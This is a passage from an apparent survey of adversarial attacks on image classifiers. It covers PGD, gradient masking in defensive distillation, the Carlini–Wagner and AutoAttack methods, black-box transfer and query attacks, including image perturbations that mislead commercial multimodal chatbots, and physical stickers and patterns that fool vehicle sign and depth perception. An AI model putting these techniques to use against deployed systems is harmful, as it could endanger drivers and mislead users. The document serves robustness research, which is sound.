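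A curved loss has many peaks, and a climb ends at whichever one lies uphill of its starting point. An attacker can therefore use random restarts, which means running the attack from several random points within the budget and keeping the best result. Mądry and his co-authors did this from 100,000 starting points for each of five example pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The climbs ended at peaks that were far apart but almost equal in height, and none was unusually high. Based on these results, Mądry's team conjectured that no attack that relies only on the gradients of the loss would find much better peaks, and they called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. They acknowledged that a few isolated higher peaks could exist that gradient steps almost never reach.

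Mądry and his co-authors measured how much the extra steps matter on networks they had hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked pictures). The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under one step and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts, so the error rate more than doubled. With small budgets the gap is often narrow, because the loss is nearly linear over such a short distance.

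A single-step attack is even less effective when the attacker needs a particular label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet pictures, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target and no limit on the size of the perturbation. The method succeeded on 2% of the pictures, while repeated small sign steps succeeded on 99%.

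Researchers who tested defences with only the one-step attack have reported some strange results. Mądry and his co-authors point to a defence by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban with a reported accuracy of 70% at an L∞ budget of 0.7. No classifier could reach that accuracy, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

The tester chooses PGD's step size, number of steps and number of restarts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses typical settings of 20 steps of ε/4 from a random start, with three restarts. Twenty steps can cover a distance of 5ε per pixel, and the permitted range is only 2ε wide, so the attack can cross it and turn back. In the paper's tests on small pictures of clothing, the loss stopped rising before the twentieth step. This is a useful check, but it shows only that the run has finished, and a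 run can also finish early because the gradient has disappeared.

### Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack

A vanishing gradient caused the field's best-known case of a defense wrongly thought to work. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added that the method also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

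The defence changes softmax, the step that turns a network's raw scores (its logits) into probabilities. Defensive distillation first divides each logit zᵢ by a number T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The defender first trains a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100. This network then labels the training pictures with probabilities instead of single answers, for example "80% seven, 20% one". The defender trains a second network of the same size on these softer labels, also at T = 100, then runs it at T = 1. The softer labels were meant to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

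During training, dividing the logits by a temperature T of 100 shrinks them, so the distilled network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits and found an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. Once the defender sets T back to 1, nothing offsets this growth. If the correct label's logit leads another by 5, the other label gets e⁻⁵ times the correct label's probability, or about 0.7% of it. With a lead of 500, the factor is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of terms weighted by (p_y − 1) for the correct label and by pᵢ for the others. When p_y rounds to 1 and the rest round to 0, every term is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient doesn't change the input.

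Distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which made the attacks fail, but the decision boundary was still close to the inputs. Researchers now call this effect gradient masking. Papernot and his co-authors had noticed the shrinkage but mistakenly offered it as the reason the defence worked. Biggio and his co-authors had run into similarly small gradients in 2013 with their PDF detectors.

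Carlini and Wagner published the first break, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), in the same month as Papernot and McDaniel's report. They took an existing attack, scaled the logits back down before the softmax and made two other small changes. The modified attack reached its target label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

That attack exploited a detail of one defence. The method that now carries the names of Carlini and Wagner is more general. It is a minimum-norm attack with a target label t, and like the method of Szegedy and his co-authors it minimises a weighted sum:

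minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here Z(x′) is the list of logits, so the calculation doesn't use the softmax. The margin term f measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest of the others. If the target's logit is 2 and the highest of the others is 5, then f = 3. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum of zero when the two logits are equal, and after that the only way to lower the sum is to make δ smaller. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by κ. The resulting confident errors are useful to an attacker who wants to fool a second model with the same picture.

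The constant c sets the weight of the margin relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the minimisation leaves the picture almost unchanged and the label stays the same. If c is too large, the first steps close the margin as quickly as possible, even if that makes δ larger than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the changes were then larger than they needed to be. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works by repeatedly narrowing the range, and rerun the whole minimisation from scratch for each value.

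Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1, and clipping them to this range after every step can interfere with optimisers whose updates depend on earlier steps. The attack avoids this by writing the altered picture as x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid picture.

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin term after testing seven candidates for f on MNIST. With random target labels, the cross-entropy loss from earlier attacks always succeeded but needed an average L2 change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin. Using logits mattered even on undefended networks, since the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

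They also built versions for the L∞ norm and the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change. Gradient descent works badly on the L∞ norm itself, because that norm penalises only the largest change and the attack gets stuck moving that change back and forth between pixels. The L∞ version therefore penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeds. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly and, after each run, freezes the pixel that contributed least. The L∞ attack could give an ImageNet picture any label they chose by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel.

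Against defensive distillation at T = 100, all three versions succeeded on every image. The sizes of the L2 changes show how little the defence had added. These are averages for random target labels:

| Data | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Success on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 100% |

The defence nearly doubles the CIFAR-10 figure, but that is still too little to count as protection. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and an L2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over them is about 0.011 each, or roughly 1% of the brightness range.

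The temperature experiment is more telling because it shows that raising the temperature made the original attack fail more often without moving the decision boundary. In the original evaluation on MNIST, attack success fell steadily from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, which looked like good evidence that the defence worked. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their L2 attack, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example.

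Dividing the logits by T makes most of the older attacks work on distilled networks, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

### AutoAttack

After 2016, showing that a few attacks had failed was no longer enough to defend a claim of robustness. But PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both have settings, usually chosen by the people who built the defence. Careless settings make a defence look better, and its designers have little reason to keep searching for ones that strengthen the attack. Carlini and others published detailed guidelines for testing defences in 2019. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of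 attacks with no settings to tune.

It has four components:

- **APGD-CE** is an automatic version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss, run once for 100 steps.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** is the same automatic PGD with a different loss, run for 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
- **Targeted FAB**, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat, moves towards it, and repeats, again for nine targets.
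- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the model.

A picture counts as broken if any of the four finds an adversarial example.

The first two components fix two faults that Croce and Hein had found in ordinary PGD, the first of which is its fixed step size. Automatic PGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points (after 22, 41 and 57 of the 100 steps, and then more often). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. The search therefore covers a wide area at first and then narrows around the best points found.

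The other fault is the cross-entropy loss, for the reason that defensive distillation had exposed: multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every answer the same and wipes out the gradient. The Carlini–Wagner margin avoids the rounding but still changes with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference between logits. With the logits sorted from largest (z₍₁₎) to smallest, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is

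DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first label is correct, the ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If they are 500, 300 and 100, the ratio is still −0.5. The targeted version works the same way, with the target's logit in the numerator.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. On 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, the best fixed-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%, and the automatic version lowered this to 54.0%. Switching the automatic version to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

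Croce and Hein then ran the full set on 49 models from recent papers on defences, with the same settings throughout. In 48 cases the robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported. It was more than ten points lower in 13 of these, including eight where it was more than 30 points lower. In the remaining case the figures differed by 0.03 points, and the paper had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. The results are also relevant to the claim that PGD is a nearly universal attack. For the hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors, AutoAttack found 44.0% where PGD had given 47.0%, and for their MNIST network 88.5% instead of 89.6%. PGD had therefore been about right for those networks, and the large errors came from defences that made gradients less informative.

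Two of those show why the set needs different kinds of attack. Pang and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% for a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. APGD with the cross-entropy loss barely lowered the network's accuracy, leaving it at 89.5%, but APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to zero. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% for a network whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. FAB failed on every picture, and the two versions of APGD left accuracies of 40% and 32%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

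This record is much of the reason AutoAttack became the standard. Its settings are fixed, so readers can compare results from different teams without wondering how hard each team tried. It is also easy to run. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, adopted AutoAttack, and after that a defence without an AutoAttack score was hard to compare with others.

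Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimal test. It can overestimate a network's robustness, as it did for the network by Xiao and colleagues. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack on that network for longer, with ten restarts, its robust accuracy on 500 pictures fell to 8%, less than half the figure from the standard version of AutoAttack. For defences that add randomness to a network's output, they had to average 20 gradients at each step and leave out FAB. Designers also know in advance exactly what their defence will face, which is a weakness of any fixed test, whatever its settings.

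### What testers use in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the amount of computation in passes. A pass is one run of the network, either forwards to get its output or backwards to get a gradient. One gradient step takes two passes, one in each direction.

| Attack | Goal | Norm | Passes per picture | Use in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Raise the loss within ε, in one step | L∞ | 2 | Too weak to serve as evidence of robustness |
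| PGD | Raise the loss within ε, in many steps | L∞, L2 | 120 for 20 steps with three restarts | Still common, especially in smaller studies |
| Carlini–Wagner | Find the smallest change that gives a target label | L2; versions for L0 and L∞ | Up to 400,000 in the original tests | Newer minimum-norm attacks have largely replaced it; its margin idea survives |
| AutoAttack | Find any error within ε with four attacks | L∞, L2, later L1 | About 190 to 6,700 for L∞ | The standard |

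The figure for the Carlini–Wagner attack comes from trying 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, though 1,000 steps usually came close to the best result. The figures for AutoAttack come from Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), who measured it on 13 models in *Adversarial Frontiers*. AutoAttack runs its component attacks one after another, and if the first one breaks a picture, the rest don't run on it. A model with 0% robust accuracy therefore took 192 passes per picture, while one with 67.8% took 6,691.

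Recent papers on defences still treat AutoAttack as the default. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adopts it in order to concentrate on network design. But a paper that reports AutoAttack results may not have run the full set of attacks. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests only a quarter of the images. It justifies these changes partly by reporting that FAB added nothing on its models, and it treats all its models alike, so its comparisons between them hold. However, on the same images, a shortened attack can only give a robust accuracy equal to or higher than the full one, so the result is not directly comparable to a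 RobustBench score.

The software used to run an attack also matters. *AttackBench* (Cinà et al., 2024) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, scoring each by how close it came to the best result that any of them achieved, across all budgets. Automatic PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, ART, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Someone who ran the attack in ART would have learned very little about the model.

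Minimum-norm attacks are now the main challenge to AutoAttack. AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one budget, and Scionis, Biggio, Roli and colleagues show that the choice of budget can strongly affect how models rank. When they varied it for 20 CIFAR-10 models under the L2 norm, 17 moved by at least five places. A minimum-norm attack avoids this choice by looking for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each picture. Once a tester knows those sizes, robust accuracy at any budget is the share of pictures that need a larger change.

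Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks into sets that use a fixed amount of computation. At AutoAttack's L2 budget, their largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models and gave robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average. Under L∞, where most past effort has gone, AutoAttack remained ahead by 0.2 points. The sets include neither the fast gradient sign method nor the original Carlini–Wagner attack. Unlike Square Attack, every attack in them uses gradients, and the team acknowledges that the sets would give misleading results for a defence that hides gradients.

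## Attacks without access to the model, and attacks on physical objects

Gradient attacks need the model's parameters, which most companies keep secret. An outsider can still build the attack on a different model and try it on the target, or send pictures to the target and learn from its answers. Attacking a physical object is harder than attacking an image file because the attacker can't set the pixels directly, and they depend on the camera, the light, the distance and the angle.

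### Transfer from a substitute model

Adversarial examples often transfer, which means a picture altered to fool one model also fools another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this to attack a classifier they could not inspect. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a classifier and returned only labels. The classifier was about 95% accurate.

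The team then simulated an attacker with none of the training data. They wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind's classifier label them, and trained their own small network, the substitute, on those labels. A hundred digits are too few to imitate a classifier, and querying it with random noise had not helped, so they made new inputs by shifting each pixel of the old ones by 0.1 in whichever direction raised the substitute's score for MetaMind's label. The substitute's output changes quickly in these directions, which makes the labels there more useful for locating the decision boundary of MetaMind's classifier. Each round of shifting, labelling and retraining doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 inputs after six rounds.

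The substitute classified only 67% of the MNIST test digits correctly, but when the team ran the fast gradient sign method on it with a budget of 0.3, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.7% of the altered digits. Another substitute, which started from 150 genuine MNIST digits, was 81.2% accurate and raised the mislabelling rate to 84.2%. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy worked at least as well as two with 71%. The attacker needs a substitute whose gradients resemble the target's, and Papernot and colleagues found that the two sets of gradients were correlated. Defences that hide the target's own gradients, such as defensive distillation, therefore don't protect against an attacker who gets gradients from a substitute.

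The team repeated the attack on classifiers trained through Amazon's and Google's services, this time using logistic regressions as substitutes, which are much simpler than neural networks. The Amazon classifier mislabelled 96.2% of the altered inputs and the Google classifier 88.9%. These were real services, but the researchers had trained the target models themselves, and a perturbation limit of 0.3 is large. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that deep networks and logistic regression could both substitute for every type of classifier it studied except decision trees.

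Targeted attacks transfer less readily. They have nevertheless become the usual test for commercial models that describe pictures in words. Such a model first turns the picture into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent its content. The attacker can't see the company's encoder, but several good ones, such as CLIP, are public. The attack takes a source picture x and a target picture x* and looks for a small change that brings their embeddings together:

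maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(x*) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f is a public encoder, or several at once, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the commercial model's secret encoder resembles the public ones, the model will describe x*. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial chatbots, reached through their ordinary web pages, described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants.

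In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved an attack that matches random crops of the two pictures. They noticed that the slopes from successive crops had almost nothing in common, even when the crops mostly overlapped. The encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of squares, so a slight shift changes the contents of every square. Averaging the slopes over several crops made the direction steadier. With a few other changes, this raised the success rate on 100 pairs of pictures from 40% to 60% for GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

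Those rates count an attack as successful if a language model judged that the description fitted the target picture. Under a stricter measure, which required the description to contain every keyword that people had chosen for the target, the improved attack succeeded on only 20%, 16% and 48% of the pairs. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. At 4/255, every attack the team tried was weak on the two GPT models.

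In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues used a larger sample, 1,000 pairs for each of five commercial models, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. At the same budget, and again with a language model as judge, their success rates ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. They also tested six other commercial models after cleaning the pictures with six methods, such as JPEG compression and smoothing. Cleaning reduced the success rate from 85.5% to an average of 68.8%, and the most effective method reduced it to 58.7%.

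### Learning from the target's answers

When a model returns scores, an attacker can measure the slopes instead of computing them. The obvious way is to change one pixel value slightly and see how the score moves, but a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a single gradient would take at least that many queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once in random directions. They draw a pattern of random noise u, ask for the score of the target label t with a little of the noise added and with the same amount subtracted, and repeat this for n patterns. The estimate of the gradient is

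g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ,

where σ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose the target label scores 0.031 with a pattern added and 0.029 with it subtracted. The pattern points partly uphill, so it enters the sum with a positive weight. A pattern that makes no difference drops out. The result is rough, but projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each slope and can make do with it.

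Some services return only the top label and its score, so the target label's score is usually missing at first. The attacker therefore starts with a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original in stages, keeping the target label on top. If the service returns no scores at all, Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to the current picture many times and use the share of noisy copies that keep the target label as a substitute score. This requires many more queries.

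The Boundary Attack in Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, uses only the model's predicted label and needs no substitute for the score. It starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original picture, which can be pure noise if any wrong label will do. It takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new position, and otherwise it tries another direction. The image moves along the decision boundary and looks more and more like the original. The attack also adjusts its step size as it runs. When far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the boundary is curving too much over that distance, so the attack takes shorter steps.

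Lowd and Meek had similarly moved from a legitimate email towards a spam message in 2005, but only against linear filters. The Boundary Attack worked on deep networks, and its final images were surprisingly close to the originals. Its median change, measured by squared L2 distance, was smaller than that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has full access to the gradients, on three ImageNet networks, but larger on MNIST.

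| What the attacker receives | Goal | Target | Success | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | A chosen label | Inception v3 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| The top label and its score | A chosen label | Inception v3 | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
| The top label only | A chosen label | Inception v3 | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |
| About ten ranked labels, with 20 substitute models to hand | Any change of the first label | Google Cloud Vision | 91% | 2.9 (average) |

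The first three rows come from Ilyas and colleagues, who used an L∞ budget of 0.05 on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They mention that Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition, charged about $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, the first attack costs under $30 per picture and the third about $6,500. The same team made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service, give a label they chose. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that one of the team's examples took roughly 20,000 queries.

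Most of the large apparent improvement in the last row, from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), comes from an easier task and from the use of substitute models, on which nearly all of the attack was computed before the first query. Google's service lists several labels for each picture, so a new first label may even be another correct one.

Later methods have also reduced the number of queries needed by attackers who have no substitute model. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the gradient-free component of AutoAttack, needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the best previous method when any wrong label counted as success. For attackers who see only labels, *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions without locating the decision boundary exactly. It tests both directions at the same distance, and if only one fools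 the model, it treats that one as better.

### Objects seen from many angles

A change worked out for one exact grid of pixels often stops working when someone prints the picture and photographs it at a slant. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the slant in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered input x′ that works on average over a whole range of conditions:

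maximise the average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of distance or a dimmer light, and y is the label the attacker wants. The distance d compares the colours of the altered and original objects as they would appear on camera, and λ sets how heavily visible change is penalised. At each step, the method averages the gradient over a new random batch of transformations and follows that average.

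For a solid object, x is the texture, meaning the colours on the object's surface, and t renders the object in a random pose. For a fixed pose, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant, so the gradient can be backpropagated through the rendering to the texture. The team also simulated camera noise and their 3D printer's colour errors.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised to look like a rifle to Inception v3, and took 100 photographs of it from different viewpoints. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as some other wrong object in 16 and as a turtle in 2. For a baseball optimised to look like espresso, the counts were 59 espresso, 31 other wrong answers and 10 correct. The network recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Fooling it under a wider range of transformations generally requires a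 larger, more visible change to the object. The researchers had access to the network's parameters throughout.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worked on a real stop sign at about the same time. They doubted that simulation captures every physical effect, so they averaged over real photographs of signs as well as synthetic changes. Their objective was

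minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + N + the average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y).

M is a mask with ones where a sticker may go and zeros elsewhere. Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to fit the sign in photograph i, and N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. To place the stickers, the team first let the attack alter the whole sign, but penalised the total size of the changes. This penalty concentrates the changes in a few sensitive places. They then restricted the attack to those places and shaped the stickers to look like graffiti.

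A few black and white stickers made the researchers' classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tested, from 5 to 40 feet away. They also filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They checked every tenth frame, and the classifier gave 84.8% of them the same label. Against a second classifier, the attack succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames checked while driving. The researchers had built both classifiers and knew their parameters. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it, as it had during the optimisation. With looser automatic cropping, the first classifier gave the target label about 70% of the time.

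An adversarial patch is designed to work in many scenes rather than on one particular object. The attacker can colour the patch in any way, and only its area is limited. The optimisation again averages over transformations, but also over different scenes and positions of the patch within them. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed sticker designed to make a classifier see a toaster. When the sticker was placed on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence, even though other objects were in view. Somebody else can design a patch and put the file online, so the person who prints and uses it needs no knowledge of the scene or of machine learning.

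### Do these attacks work on real vehicles?

The stop-sign stickers almost immediately drew the objection that they fooled a classifier, which labels a picture that already shows a sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene using a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the leading detectors still recognised the stickered signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector called YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts an earlier dispute of the same kind, over whether printed examples still work when the viewpoint changes. In both disputes, the sceptics were right about the attacks they tested, but a stronger attack followed.

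None of this work involved a commercially sold car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, but results from one system are weak evidence about others.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers using two public detectors as substitutes. Then they drove each car towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign and watched whether the dashboard displayed it. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector, two worked in all three runs and the rest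 never worked. This success rate of 6.7% is far below the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models. Poor rebuilding of the attacks probably doesn't explain the difference, because the rebuilt versions did about as well as the published ones, or better, on the original test models.

Part of the explanation may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang's team showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, and cleared it from memory only after passing its position. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Suppose there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each. The usual score, an average over frames, is 90%, but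 the chance that the car misses the sign at all ten moments is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. With a 10% chance at each moment, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks in this way, some that had scored between 50% and 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the detector. By the same reasoning, the sticker attack's success in 84.8% of frames in the drive-by test is weak evidence that a car with such a memory would miss the sign.

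Memory cannot explain all of the failures. The attacks fooled only one car, which was one of the three that remember signs. They never fooled the car without a memory, most likely because the stickers did not transfer to its detector. The tests also took place at 5 miles per hour in a rooftop car park. A car covers the last 50 metres in about 22 seconds at that speed and in under 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so the cameras had far more chances to see the sign than they would have on a road.

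Signs are only one of the things a car has to recognise. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a news release from September 2026, describes an attack on depth. Many vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted, and a larger shift means a closer object:

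distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.1 metres apart, a shift of 10 pixels between the two images means an object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels matches just as well and gives a distance of 5 metres. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made a self-driving vehicle's perception system underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking.

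This attack depends much less on transfer than the stickers do, because the ambiguity comes from the geometry. Rampazzi's team found the same weakness across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A striped fence can have the same effect without an attacker, which makes it a safety problem rather than an adversarial example. The release shows that the failure can happen on a real vehicle, but it gives no success rates. The team has developed fixes, one of which recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from choosing the wrong match.

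Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, review many more physical attacks from the wider literature. One team used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80 km/h. Another made patches that reflect a car's own headlights and so have no effect by day. Gupta and Passerone conclude that, compared with poisoning the training data or tampering with the model, attacks through the input can require only low to medium skill, because the attacker needs no access to the vehicle and can cheaply reproduce a working object in other places.

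That ranking is by effort, and it is compatible with the low success rate on commercial cars. A random published sticker will probably fail on a random car. But the two that worked in Wang's tests worked every time, and an attacker who can rent the same model of car can find out beforehand which stickers work on it.

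## Why adversarial examples exist

When Szegedy and his co-authors found adversarial examples in deep networks, nobody could explain why they existed. Researchers first guessed that the cause was extreme nonlinearity or overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. They have since proposed that networks are too linear, that inputs in high-dimensional space are always close to ones the network gets wrong, that pictures contain predictive patterns too faint for people to notice, and that training sets are too small. Any explanation has to account for why a change in the right direction fools a network when far larger random noise does not, and why a change made for one network often fools another.

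### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed adversarial examples to models' linearity, reversing the early guess that nonlinearity caused them. Its argument starts with the fast gradient sign method applied to a linear classifier. If the classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by εmn. With enough inputs, a change too small to see can therefore move the score a long way.

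According to this argument, deep networks behave much like linear classifiers because designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. Most are built from units such as the ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Input changes that fool a linear classifier should therefore fool deep networks too.

The main evidence for the linear explanation is that the fast gradient sign method, which treats the loss as a straight line, fools deep networks in a single step. Depth isn't necessary, since a softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9% of MNIST digits at a budget of ε = 0.25. If the explanation is right, training on random noise should give little protection, because random changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a network on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε, and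 it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network.

The argument that εmn grows with n assumes that m stays the same, which need not be true. Doubling the height and width of every digit turns each pixel into four identical ones, and a classifier can give each copy a quarter of the old weight. All its scores then stay the same, and so does the effect of changing every pixel by ε. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the related objection that the argument ignores how far the picture is from the decision boundary, which affects whether a given ε changes the label. The paper's further claim that linear models have no adversarial examples is too strong, since a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s failed on 99% of attacked digits.

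For a linear classifier, the smallest L∞ change that flips the label is the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For the earlier example with 784 weights of size 0.05, that is about 0.02. Suppose a second classifier uses only 40 pixels that are white in every 3 and black in every 7, again with weights of 0.05 and with its threshold halfway between black and white. A 3 scores 1 and the weights sum to 2, so the attacker has to change each of those pixels by 0.5. The second classifier is about 25 times as robust as the first, although both are linear. Training can also favour robust weights. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained logistic regression this way, subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the score of the correct label.

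The linear argument explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why ordinary training produces weights that allow it. It is also incomplete for deep networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples lie where the loss is clearly curved, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

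### Errors in high-dimensional space

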